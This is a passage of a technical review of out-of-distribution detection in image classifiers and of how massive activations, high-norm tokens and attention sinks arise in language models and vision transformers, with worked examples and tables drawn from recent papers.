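*RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2023), by the same researchers, introduces RankWeight, which removes the top component of the weight matrix of the last layer before the classifier. RankWeight needs only one decomposition for the whole network. On the ResNetv2-101, its FPR95 was 52.95% alone and 16.13% combined with RankFeat. The theory again concerns an upper bound, which shrinks by the ratio of the matrix's second singular value to its first. That ratio is the same for every image, so it can't explain why ID and OOD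 images become easier to separate.

### A large singular value with a small feature norm

A feature map can have a large top singular value even if its pooled feature vector is short. The two maps below have two channels and four positions, and each pooled feature again serves as a logit:

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 7, 0, 0, 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
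| Singular values | 5.2 and 2 | 7 and 2 |
| Norm of the whole map | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Pooled features | (2.25, 0.5) | (1.75, 0.5) |
| Feature norm | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Energy score | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Energy score after removing the top component | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The unfamiliar image has a larger top singular value and the same second one, which is the pattern Song and colleagues describe. But its feature norm is smaller, because its strong activation occupies a single position and averaging divides it by four. In general, the top component adds s₁/√P to the length of the pooled vector if it is spread evenly over all P positions, but only s₁/P if it is in one position. With 225 positions, the first is 15 times the second.

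Removing the top component makes detection worse here. The energy score ranks the two images correctly before the removal but can't distinguish them afterwards. The familiar image's score also falls more, by 1.44 versus 1.03, although its top singular value is smaller.

Real out-of-distribution images don't always have such isolated peaks. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel across spatial positions. In most channels of a ResNet-50, all three were larger for ImageNet photographs than for images of textures.

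| Quantity | Network | Unfamiliar images compared with familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pooled features | ResNet-50 | Smaller |
| Average activation of each unit | ResNet-50 | More uneven, with a few very strong units |
| Maximum and spread within each channel | ResNet-50 | Smaller in most channels |
| Top singular value of the feature map | ResNetv2-101 | Larger |

The three results for the ResNet-50 are consistent if unfamiliar images produce weaker activations in most channels and very strong ones in a few. The ResNetv2-101 seems to behave differently. A map's total energy, the sum of its squared singular values, equals P times the sum over channels of the squared mean plus the variance. The channel measurements therefore suggest that familiar images have more energy than unfamiliar ones in the ResNet-50, while the singular values suggest that they have less in the ResNetv2-101.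 The OOD images also differed, since Song and colleagues plotted the singular values for pictures of scenes.

Batch normalisation can't explain the large singular values in the ResNetv2-101. That model belongs to Google's BiT family, which uses group normalisation.

### Tests on other networks

RankFeat's success depends heavily on the network. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) compared it with other methods on the OpenOOD benchmark. With a ResNet-50, RankFeat had an AUROC of 50.99% on OOD images similar to the training data and 53.93% on very different ones, both close to chance. The energy score on unmodified activations reached 75.89% and 89.47%.

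Removing a weight component can also make detection worse. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) tested RankWeight on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. RankWeight did worse than the plain energy score on all three OOD sets, and on textures AUROC fell from 76.9% to 65.3%. The paper's own method combines weights saved at different points in training and learns how much of each top component to keep. It raised the energy score's AUROC on house numbers from 84.8% to 88.4%, but lowered it slightly on textures.

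Clipping is more robust, though it doesn't always help. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared it with a method that gives every image the same set of activation values. They sort the features of many ID images by size and average them rank by rank. For a new image, they replace the strongest feature with the highest of these reference values, the second-strongest with the second-highest, and so on. The table gives the FPR95 of each method:

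| Training data and network | Energy score alone | Clipping | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.24% | 51.12% | 40.16% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.46% | 42.46% | 40.92% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 72.29% | 49.01% | 46.87% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 93.29% | 64.06% | 45.29% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 88.48% | 66.15% | 55.19% |

After this replacement, all images have the same feature norm, because their feature vectors contain the same numbers in different orders. The method still beats the unmodified energy score in all five cases. Much of the information about familiarity therefore lies in which units are strong, not in the vector's length. Guglielmo and Masana also found that raising weak activations and lowering strong ones each helped on its own, so overly strong activations are only part of the problem.

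ConvNeXt and ViT use layer normalisation, so the benefit of clipping isn't limited to networks with batch normalisation. However, Hassan and colleagues found no benefit for ConvNeXt-B on a different selection of OOD images, where clipping raised FPR95 from 50.31% to 51.60%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) clipped the feature map before its last pooling step instead of the final features. On average, this worsened all nine scores tested in both VGG-13 and ResNet-18, although clipping helped some scores on CIFAR-100.

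The assumption that OOD activations are more variable doesn't always hold either. Guglielmo and Masana compared the ratio of the mean activation to the standard deviation in four standard setups, all with ReLU features. In three of them, the ratio was higher for OOD images, so their activations varied less relative to the mean.

### Using what pooling and the classifier discard

Hassan and colleagues add information about strong activations instead of suppressing them. Their method, DAVIS, either replaces each pooled feature with its channel's maximum or adds a multiple of the channel's standard deviation to the feature. Both statistics are usually larger for ID images, so this widens the gap between ID and OOD images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the maximum reduced one detector's FPR95 from 30.92% to 10.46%.

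DAVIS and clipping act on different quantities, even though they seem to make opposite changes. An ID image may have a strong peak at one position but a moderate average. Clipping the average then has almost no effect, while DAVIS raises the image's score. Clipping removes much of the score of an OOD image that has a very high average in one channel. DAVIS needs a feature map that the network averages over positions, so it doesn't apply directly to early vision transformers, which classify an image from a single special token.

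ActSub, a method from Zöngür and colleagues, divides the final features by their effect on the classifier. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features but only 1,000 ImageNet classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the logits. ActSub uses SVD of the output weights to find these directions and others that have little effect. It then splits each feature vector into a decisive part along the directions with the largest singular values and an insignificant part along the rest. It places the boundary where the two parts have about the same average norm on training images.

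ActSub scores the insignificant part by its cosine similarity to those of the most similar training images, which ignores its length. It adjusts the strong activations only in the decisive part and then computes an energy score. With the ResNet-50 on OpenOOD, the AUROC results were:

| Score | OOD images similar to ID | Very different OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant part | 67.51% | 92.74% |
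| Decisive part | 84.90% | 93.58% |
| Both combined | 84.24% | 96.96% |

The insignificant part is useful mainly for images that are very different from the training images. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training leaves this part largely unchanged, so it still carries general information about the input, much as a random network would.

They also found that a direction can be dominant in the activations but almost irrelevant to the classifier. Moving a feature vector along one direction raises all logits equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. In the ResNet-50, this direction nearly coincided with the right singular vector for the smallest nonzero singular value of the output weights, yet it aligned more closely with the top principal component of the training activations than with any other component. A large projection onto the top principal component may therefore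 have little effect on the predicted class.

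## How a few tokens acquire very large norms in transformers

The longest activation vectors in a language model depend much less on the input than the strong activations that clipping and RankFeat suppress, which depend on what an image shows. LLaMA2-7B creates these long vectors in one block of weights near its input, carries them through most of its layers and cancels them near its output. This happens at the first token of almost any text.

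### The residual stream and its blocks

LLaMA2-7B gives each token a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Both add their output to the hidden state, which is therefore a running total:

hidden state = initial token vector + output of block 1 + output of block 2 + …

Researchers call this total the residual stream. If one block adds a very long vector, that vector stays in the total until a later block adds its opposite.

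Tokens exchange information only in the attention blocks, because the feed-forward blocks process each token separately. An attention block computes a query, a key and a value from each token's normalised hidden state, all of them shorter vectors than the hidden state. For each token, it takes the dot products of the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. LLaMA2-7B does this 32 times in parallel in each attention block. Each copy is called an attention head and has its own matrices for computing queries, keys and values.

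### The jump in the second layer

Wang and colleagues found that the jump in norm in LLaMA2-7B happens in the feed-forward block of the second layer. The average norm of first tokens rises from 3.49 before this block to 932.25 after it, a 267-fold increase.

They also collected every hidden state with a norm above 500 from 1,000 rows of Wikipedia text. The average angle between two of these states was only 3.1 degrees, even when they came from different texts, layers and positions. In seven other models, the average ranged from 1.0 degree in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 8.0 degrees in Pythia-160M.

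To find what causes the jump in norm, Wang and colleagues approximated the feed-forward block with a matrix and fed each of the matrix's right singular vectors to the real block. Only the leading one, the trigger direction, produced a very long output. Just before the block, first tokens had a projection of about 1.5 onto this direction, which is a cosine of about 0.43 for a vector of length 3.49. The same tokens had much smaller projections when they came second in the text.

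The output points in a different direction from the trigger, close to the second layer's leading left singular vector. Finding the cause of a large norm therefore requires projecting onto the trigger direction before the feed-forward block. A projection after the block should use the output direction.

Wang and colleagues also removed the trigger component from the tokens just before the block. The large norms disappeared, but the model then produced random text. The trained model therefore depends on the jump, even though the jump is nearly the same for every text.

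### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A matrix approximation can't show why the output grows so sharply, because the block multiplies two functions of its input. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues analysed this multiplication. Let h be the normalised hidden state. Each of the block's 11,008 internal units i has two weight vectors, gᵢ (the gate) and uᵢ (the up-projection), and a third matrix with entries dₖᵢ (the down-projection) combines the units into output coordinate k:

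outputₖ = Σᵢ dₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ·h) · (uᵢ·h)

SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Sun and colleagues found that it barely changes the gate values of high-norm tokens in this block. Without it, each output coordinate is a quadratic form:

outputₖ ≈ Σᵢ dₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀSₖh

Here Sₖ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Its perpendicular unit eigenvectors s₁, s₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … split the form into separate squares:

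hᵀSₖh = λ₁(s₁·h)² + λ₂(s₂·h)² + …

For the few coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Calling it λ and its eigenvector s leaves λ(s·h)². RMS normalisation gives h a length of √d, so s·h = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. The output is therefore

outputₖ ≈ λ d cos²θ

The last step printed in the paper gives λ√d cos θ instead, which omits the square. The difference matters, as an example with d = 4,096 and an illustrative eigenvalue of 2.5 shows:

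| Cosine with the trigger direction | Angle | Output coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64, typical of a random direction | 89.1° | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 25.6 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2,560 |

A cosine ten times as large gives an output 100 times as large. The last value is close to 2,622, the largest coordinate that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in LLaMA2-7B. A token can reach this value even at an angle of 60 degrees to the trigger direction.

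In the real block, a unit whose gate vector lies along s amplifies only tokens that point along s. A token pointing the opposite way gets a large negative gate value, which SiLU turns into almost zero. The quadratic formula therefore doesn't apply to that token, although its square would give the same output for both directions.

The same mechanism explains why high-norm tokens share a direction. Sun and colleagues found that the matrices Sₖ of all the affected coordinates have nearly the same leading eigenvector, s. A single internal unit can cause this if its gate and up-projection vectors both point along s, because it then adds a multiple of (s·h)² to every output coordinate. The multiples depend only on the down-projection entries, so they are the same for every token. Suppose two coordinates have eigenvalues of 2.5 and −1. A token whose cosine with s is 0.5 gets the values 2,560 and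 −1,024 in those coordinates, while one with a cosine of 0.4 gets 1,638 and −655. The ratio between the two values is the same for both tokens, so they differ in length but not in direction.

The weights fit this description. Sun and colleagues found unusually large down-projection entries for units whose gate and up-projection vectors are nearly parallel. An and colleagues found extreme weights in the same block of LLaMA2-7B and traced the largest activations to coordinates 1415 and 2533. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the pattern of massive activations to weight columns with the same shape.

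### How the first token reaches the trigger direction

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is always one. The attention block therefore applies the same matrix to the normalised hidden state of every first token. Sun and colleagues conclude that this fixed transformation turns first tokens towards the trigger direction. A later token usually receives a mixture of values from several tokens, and this mixture differs from text to text.

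Wang and colleagues replaced the first token's learned vector with each of 32,000 random vectors. After the second layer, these also had larger norms than ordinary later tokens, although often smaller norms than real first tokens. The transformation therefore works to some extent even on vectors the model never saw in training.

Punctuation marks such as full stops can acquire the same large norm later in a text. Sun and colleagues attribute this to self-attention in early layers, where these tokens attend mostly to themselves and so receive nearly the same treatment as a first token. But when Wang and colleagues removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and fed in each vocabulary item alone, the full stop and the newline still produced large norms. In this model, these tokens' initial vectors and the feed-forward blocks are evidently enough to produce large norms without attention.

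### One emergence layer or several

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute massive activations to one "Massive Emergence Layer" in each model, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. They emphasise the normalisation before the feed-forward block more than Sun and colleagues do. This normalisation gives every token's vector the same length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. At layer 7, the first token's vector comes out much longer than the others because more of its size lies in coordinates with large gains.

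This fits the quadratic amplifier. Sun and colleagues include the gain in the gate and up-projection matrices. Because both contain the gain, doubling it on the coordinates that make up the trigger direction would quadruple the output.

Shi and colleagues also removed each part of the layer in turn. Without the normalisation, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token's activations were still elevated in intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones. The second result is hard to reconcile with the claim that massive activations emerge in only one layer.

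In other measurements, the number of layers that add massive activations appears to vary between models. Sun and colleagues place the first jump at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, as do Shi and colleagues. But Sun and colleagues found that layer 5 of Qwen2.5-7B also adds massive activations, and Wang and colleagues found several such layers in Phi3-Medium.

### How the norm falls again

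Between layers 3 and 30 of LLaMA2-7B, the blocks add little to the high-norm tokens. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, the values that intermediate blocks add to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 then adds a vector of similar length in the opposite direction.

Wang and colleagues describe this cancellation with eigenvectors. If a layer changes a hidden state x into x + Rx, and the result is nearly zero, then

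Rx ≈ −x

The high-norm direction must therefore be close to an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue, and Wang and colleagues found such an eigenvector at layer 31. Singular values alone can't show the cancellation because they are never negative. They measure how strongly R stretches x, but not whether the result points along x or against it.

Researchers disagree about how abruptly the norms fall. Wang et al. and Sun et al. attribute the fall to a single layer in LLaMA2-7B, whereas An et al. describe a gradual cancellation over the final layers of the same model. Sun et al. report that four blocks contribute to the fall in Qwen2.5-14B. Shi et al. report that the first token develops massive activations again in the last two layers, without determining why.

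### From a large norm to an attention sink

After normalisation, the next attention block receives nearly the same vector for different high-norm tokens. Suppose the second layer gives two tokens the same vector of length 932, and each token also has a remainder of length 10 that carries information specific to that token. If the remainders are perpendicular to each other and to the shared vector, the two hidden states are less than one degree apart.

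In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how constant this vector is. In LLaMA2-7B, the variance of these tokens' normalised coordinates across texts was about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. They call the vector a bias vector because it acts like a constant stored in the model. They also suggest that a model can have several such vectors, whereas Wang and colleagues found a single direction in each model they examined.

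The attention heads turn this constant vector into an attention sink. The high-norm token's normalised vector is almost perpendicular to those of ordinary tokens, but after multiplication by the key matrix, the cosine between its key and theirs is about −0.55. Ordinary tokens' queries have a cosine of about 0.50 with the sink's key and about −0.20 with the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the sink gets a high attention score from almost every token.

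The value matrix has the opposite effect. The constant vector lies along directions that this matrix shrinks almost to zero, so the token receives much of the attention but contributes almost nothing to the output. If a is the attention weight on the sink, a head's output is

a × (sink's value) + (1 − a) × (weighted average of the other values)

With a sink value near zero, only the second term remains. For example, if the sink has a score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the softmax gives the sink a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%. The head then outputs only 6% of the average of the other ten tokens' values. For a query that gives all 11 tokens the same score, it outputs 91% of that average. The sink lets a head reduce its output when it has little to add, even though the attention weights must sum to one.

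An and colleagues tested this explanation by training five versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each. One had ordinary attention. Two added a vector to the attention output, fixed in one version and varying in size with the context in the other, and both still developed extreme activations. Another version added a learned key and value that every token could attend to, and the last scaled the attention output by a factor that depended on the context. These two changes prevented extreme activations, and both let a head reduce its output without using a real token as the sink.

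### Keeping the sink at different positions

Many language models, including LLaMA2-7B, use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on position in the text. Each pair rotates at a different speed. As the text gets longer, this rotation could move a query away from the sink's key.

Chen and colleagues found that two coordinates supply about 75% of the positive part of the sink's attention score. In about 80% of cases, these two form a rotating pair, usually a slow one. An and colleagues had earlier found that coordinates 58 and 122 align high-norm tokens' queries and keys in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B. Each head there has 128 coordinates and pairs coordinate i with i + 64, so 58 and 122 form a pair. With the usual settings, this pair turns by only about 14 degrees over 1,000 positions, while the fastest pair turns by 57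 degrees at every position.

If the sink is a constant, the model shouldn't need to compute it again for every text. Chen and colleagues set the high-norm tokens' activations to zero, inserted stored average keys and values in the following layers, and restored the tokens' hidden states near the end of the network. LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on eight reasoning tests stayed at 62.44%, while Mistral-7B's fell from 66.89% to 65.84%. These results explain why removing the trigger component was so harmful, since the trained model depends on the effect of the constant vector but hardly on the text-specific information in it.

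### Separating large norms from attention sinks

Attention sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, usually changing one part of the design or training at a time. They counted an attention head as having a sink if one position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

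| Change | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Each block's output also normalised | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Same, but inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each coordinate alone | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the hidden state | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
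| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Feed-forward block replaced by one linear layer | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |

The three changes to normalisation reduced the largest activation by at least 86%, yet the share of heads with a sink stayed above 40%. Restricting the loss to later positions made the largest activation ten times as large but removed most of the sinks. A very large norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread sinks. Models without massive activations also predicted text about as well, so the damage from removing them after training doesn't mean that every language model needs them.

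The gates reduced both phenomena, which agrees with the experiments by An and colleagues. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current hidden state, which gives the head another way to reduce its output. The last row shows that large activations can develop without the quadratic amplifier. A single linear layer can't multiply two functions of its input, yet the model still developed activations of several hundred, which accumulated over several layers instead of appearing in one jump.

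These results conflict with Shi and colleagues' conclusion that massive activations cause attention sinks. They found that sinks appear in the layers after the emergence layer, and that masking some of the first token's coordinates before attention weakens the sinks. This supports a causal link in the models they tested, but the models with modified normalisation show that training can produce sinks in other ways.

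The link may also differ between ordinary models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. The effects of clamping the three most extreme coordinates also depended on the architecture.

Gates don't always reduce both large norms and attention sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate after attention in Pythia-410M lowered the peak token norm from 726.7 to 186.6 and weakened the sinks. In the smaller models tested in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate lowered the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 but left the share of attention on the sink almost unchanged.

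### How the norms grow during training

Large norms appear early in training. Wang and colleagues found them in the Pythia models after 5,000 of 143,000 steps. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked individual coordinates in Pythia models and in smaller models they trained themselves.

The affected coordinates depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M had no top-three coordinates in common. In the main run, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the largest by about step 4,000. Their share of the sink token's squared norm grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. The trigger mechanism may therefore be common to many models, but the direction must be measured for each training run. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction. Wang and colleagues found very small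 angles between the directions in LLaMA2-7B and its fine-tuned versions, but an angle of nearly 90 degrees between those in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

McClendon and colleagues build on an explanation by Chen, Lin and Yao of why training favours a large norm. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients accumulate there. The gradient that passes back through RMS normalisation shrinks by the same factor as the hidden state, its root-mean-square size rms(x) = ‖x‖/√d:

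gradient at x ≤ (largest gain) × (gradient after normalisation) / rms(x)

In LLaMA2-7B, a norm of 932.25 corresponds to an rms of 14.6, and a norm of 46.88 to an rms of 0.73. For the same incoming gradient, the upper limit is therefore about 20 times lower for the first token than for an ordinary one. Chen, Lin and Yao also weakened the gradients through the attention values. Massive activations then became much smaller, but attention sinks persisted, as in the normalisation experiments by Sun and colleagues.

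The bound depends on the norm of the whole vector, not on its largest coordinate. When McClendon and colleagues removed individual large coordinates from a model with 51 million parameters, the product of gradient size and rms stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest coordinate changed the rms by only about 5%. In Pythia-410M at step 16,000, removing any one of the three leading coordinates lowered the attention on the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

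The gradient bound gives a reason for the growth but sets no upper limit. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay limits it. When they switched weight decay off near the peak, the typical activation size kept rising; with weight decay on, the typical size fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. The peak of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is here the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak.

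The much larger models of Sun and colleagues behaved similarly. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens lowered it to 1,848, while the share of heads with a sink rose to 63.3%.

The optimiser also contributes. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients are too weak to maintain the large coordinates against weight decay, but become strong enough once AdamW rescales them. This supports Elhage and colleagues' suspicion that Adam causes extreme values to line up with single coordinates. The finding doesn't explain why some of the early large coordinates survive and others fade.

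The three main accounts from 2026 cover different stages. Shi and colleagues identify where the jump happens, Chen and colleagues describe what later layers do with the resulting vector, and McClendon and colleagues study how training sets its size. All three groups agree that the vector is nearly independent of the text and persists through the residual stream.

### Gradual growth in vision transformers

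*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports high-norm tokens in several vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, the norms of these tokens separate from the rest around layer 15. These tokens appear only after about a third of training and only in the three largest of six model sizes. In language models, high-norm tokens appear early in training and in small models too.

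Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, measured average norms of 434.0 for these tokens and 57.6 for normal ones in the last layer of the same model. They proposed that the norm builds up through repeated multiplication. For example, if every layer increases a vector's component along one direction by 20% and leaves the rest unchanged, a component of 1 grows to about 38 after 20 layers. If the vector also has a perpendicular component of 10, its norm grows from about 10 to about 40, and it ends up pointing almost entirely along the amplified direction.

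To test this, they approximated each layer with a matrix and multiplied these matrices together up to a given layer. From layer 20 onwards, the leading left singular vector of the product was very close to the direction of the high-norm tokens, so they call these tokens singular defects. When they reduced the largest singular values of the weights, the high norms fell, which is evidence that the weights help cause them.

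The accumulated product matters less in a language model, where one layer produces most of the large norm. Wang and colleagues warn that using it for LLaMA2-7B could wrongly attribute the large norm to the intermediate layers. The direction stays nearly the same between the norm's jump and its fall in LLaMA2-7B, but changes from layer to layer in DINOv2.

The two studies of DINOv2 disagree about what the high-norm tokens contain. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified the type of aircraft in 79.1% of images when given a high-norm token and 17.1% when given a normal one. They concluded that the model uses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Wang and colleagues argued that the high-norm tokens contain almost no information about the input, because their directions differ on average by only 3.1 degrees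 within an image and 5.5 degrees between images.

Vectors separated by a small angle can still carry useful information. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 42, which is almost as long as a normal token's vector. A classifier can use that difference even though the shared direction accounts for most of the norm, so the classification results are compatible with the small angles.

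Darcet and colleagues removed the high norms from the patches by training models with extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead traced the high norms to specific neurons and edited their activations in an already trained model. So norms that grow gradually can still depend on a small set of neurons.

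Large norms can arise without causal attention, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The image transformer DINOv2 produces high-norm tokens although its patches attend in all directions. Wang and colleagues suspected that causal attention plays a central role in producing large norms in language models. They found no high-norm tokens in BERT and similar models, which attend in both directions, or among the first tokens of Mistral, which limits attention to a sliding window. But Shi and colleagues and An and colleagues both found massive activations in Mistral-7B. Causal attention may still explain why the first token is affected so consistently.

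## Whether high-norm tokens are unusual inputs

A very large norm is evidence of an unusual text only if ordinary texts rarely contain one. In LLaMA2-7B, almost every text has one at its first token. If 99% of ordinary texts and 99% of unusual texts contain a high-norm token, finding one doesn't change the odds that a text is unusual. Flagging the token with the largest norm in each text works no better, since it would mostly pick out the first token.

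### Position and token identity

An and colleagues found that the extreme activations in LLaMA2-7B occur on first tokens and on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as the full stop. About 95% of the tokens with extreme activations also received extreme amounts of attention.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of a token's position from that of its identity. LLaMA2-7B uses position only in attention, so the large norms that remained when they removed attention had to come from the tokens themselves. Four of the five largest belonged to the English full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the start-of-text marker.

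Even random vectors placed in the first position got larger norms than ordinary later tokens, which shows the effect of position. These vectors also directly test whether a large norm is a sign of unfamiliarity, because they did not appear in the model's training data. Their norms were often smaller than those of real first tokens, so a detector that flagged the largest norms among first tokens would tend to pick common words over random vectors.

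The norm of a full stop doesn't depend only on the token's identity either. Wang and colleagues report that the first full stop in a text has a large norm whatever comes before it, and conclude that attention plays little part in such cases. But the feed-forward blocks apply the same function to every full stop, so if later full stops in the same text have ordinary norms, attention must be keeping those norms small.

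### Differences between models and tokenisers

McClendon and colleagues found that the longest vector doesn't always belong to the first token, so they looked for the position with the largest activations in each model.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides an indirect test for several models. A few very long vectors can dominate the top principal component, so Delisle and Tan recomputed it without the first position of each text. If the component's share of the variance stays high, other tokens must also have very large norms. They also measured how much the model's average loss per token rose when they deleted the component, and when they replaced each token's projection onto it with the average for that token's position.

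| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share without first position | Rise in loss, component deleted | Rise in loss, positional average used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.01 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.87 | 1.86 |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the large norms depend almost entirely on token position. Both models need the component, but replacing it with its average at each position works as well as keeping the actual value, so it carries almost no information about a particular text. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, some later tokens also have large norms, and the positional average works less well because these tokens occur at different positions in different texts.

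The same text can also gain or lose high-norm tokens depending on whether the tokeniser adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before it. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives this token. When Delisle and Tan left it out, the component's share excluding the first position rose from 2.9% to 91.3%, which suggests that later tokens had acquired large norms. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the BOS token instead lowered the component's share over all tokens from 76.5% to 8.8%.

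### Long runs of a repeated token

An unusual input does come with a large norm when it repeats one token hundreds or thousands of times. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why language models often fail to repeat a word when asked. They found that the repeated token's norm grew with the number of repetitions until it was close to that of the BOS token.

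| Model | Repetitions needed | Layer where the norm jumps | Units responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | Third | 1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1,000 | Second | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | Second | 2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1,200 | Second | 2 |

To find the units responsible, Yona and colleagues ranked the internal units of a feed-forward block by how much they added to the BOS token's hidden state, then set the top-ranked units to zero. Zeroing one or two units sharply reduced the norms of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens, so their large norms have a common cause.

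In LLaMA2-7B, the explanation begins in the first attention block, where a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key. The heads therefore give more weight to other tokens, but the first token can attend only to itself. This makes its output so distinctive that a single unit in the next feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

In a long run of copies, the other tokens are mostly the same token. Rotary position embedding changes the queries and keys but not the values, so every copy has the same value v. If p is the total attention weight on the text before the run, a head's output at the last copy is

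p × (weighted average of the earlier values) + (1 − p) × v

When p is close to zero, the output is close to v, which is what the head would output if the token stood alone at the start of a text. Suppose five tokens precede the run and each gets 20 times the weight of a copy. Then p is 50% after 100 copies, 9% after 1,000 and 2.4% after 4,000. This may be why a large norm takes so many repetitions to produce.

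Yona and colleagues prove that, as a token is repeated more times in a row, the representation of its last copy converges to that of the token alone, in a transformer with any number of layers. For one layer, the difference is at most a constant times the number of tokens before the first copy divided by the number of copies. In LLaMA2-7B, representations after the first attention block showed clear convergence within 500 repetitions.

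However, repeating the tokens "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no attention sinks in LLaMA2-7B. These tokens may just need longer runs, since the theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the number of copies a real model needs. Yona and colleagues also found that the first attention block of LLaMA2-7B works differently from those of the other three models, although all four have units that produce the large norms.

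The norm is partly useful as a warning sign, because a very large norm on an ordinary word deep in a text can reveal a long repetition. But the norm is large there because the word has come to resemble a first token, and it doesn't measure how rare the text is. A run of 1,000 copies is as strange for Llama 3 as for LLaMA2-7B, but it would probably go unnoticed in Llama 3, which needs about 4,000 copies to produce a very large norm.

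Models in this state can produce unrelated text, including memorised training data, which makes the failure a security concern. Yona and colleagues reduced the failure by holding one unit at its normal value at every position after the first. Scores on five benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in each of the three models tested. Removing the trigger component from all tokens, including the first, had made LLaMA2-7B produce random text, so the model seems to rely mainly on the large norm of the first token.

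### High-norm image patches

Wang and colleagues note that high-norm patches in DINOv2 are scattered over the image and tend to lie in areas with little meaning. Darcet and colleagues concluded that these patches store information about the whole picture. Even if they do, a map of patch norms would be a poor guide to strange objects, because it would mostly highlight plain background.

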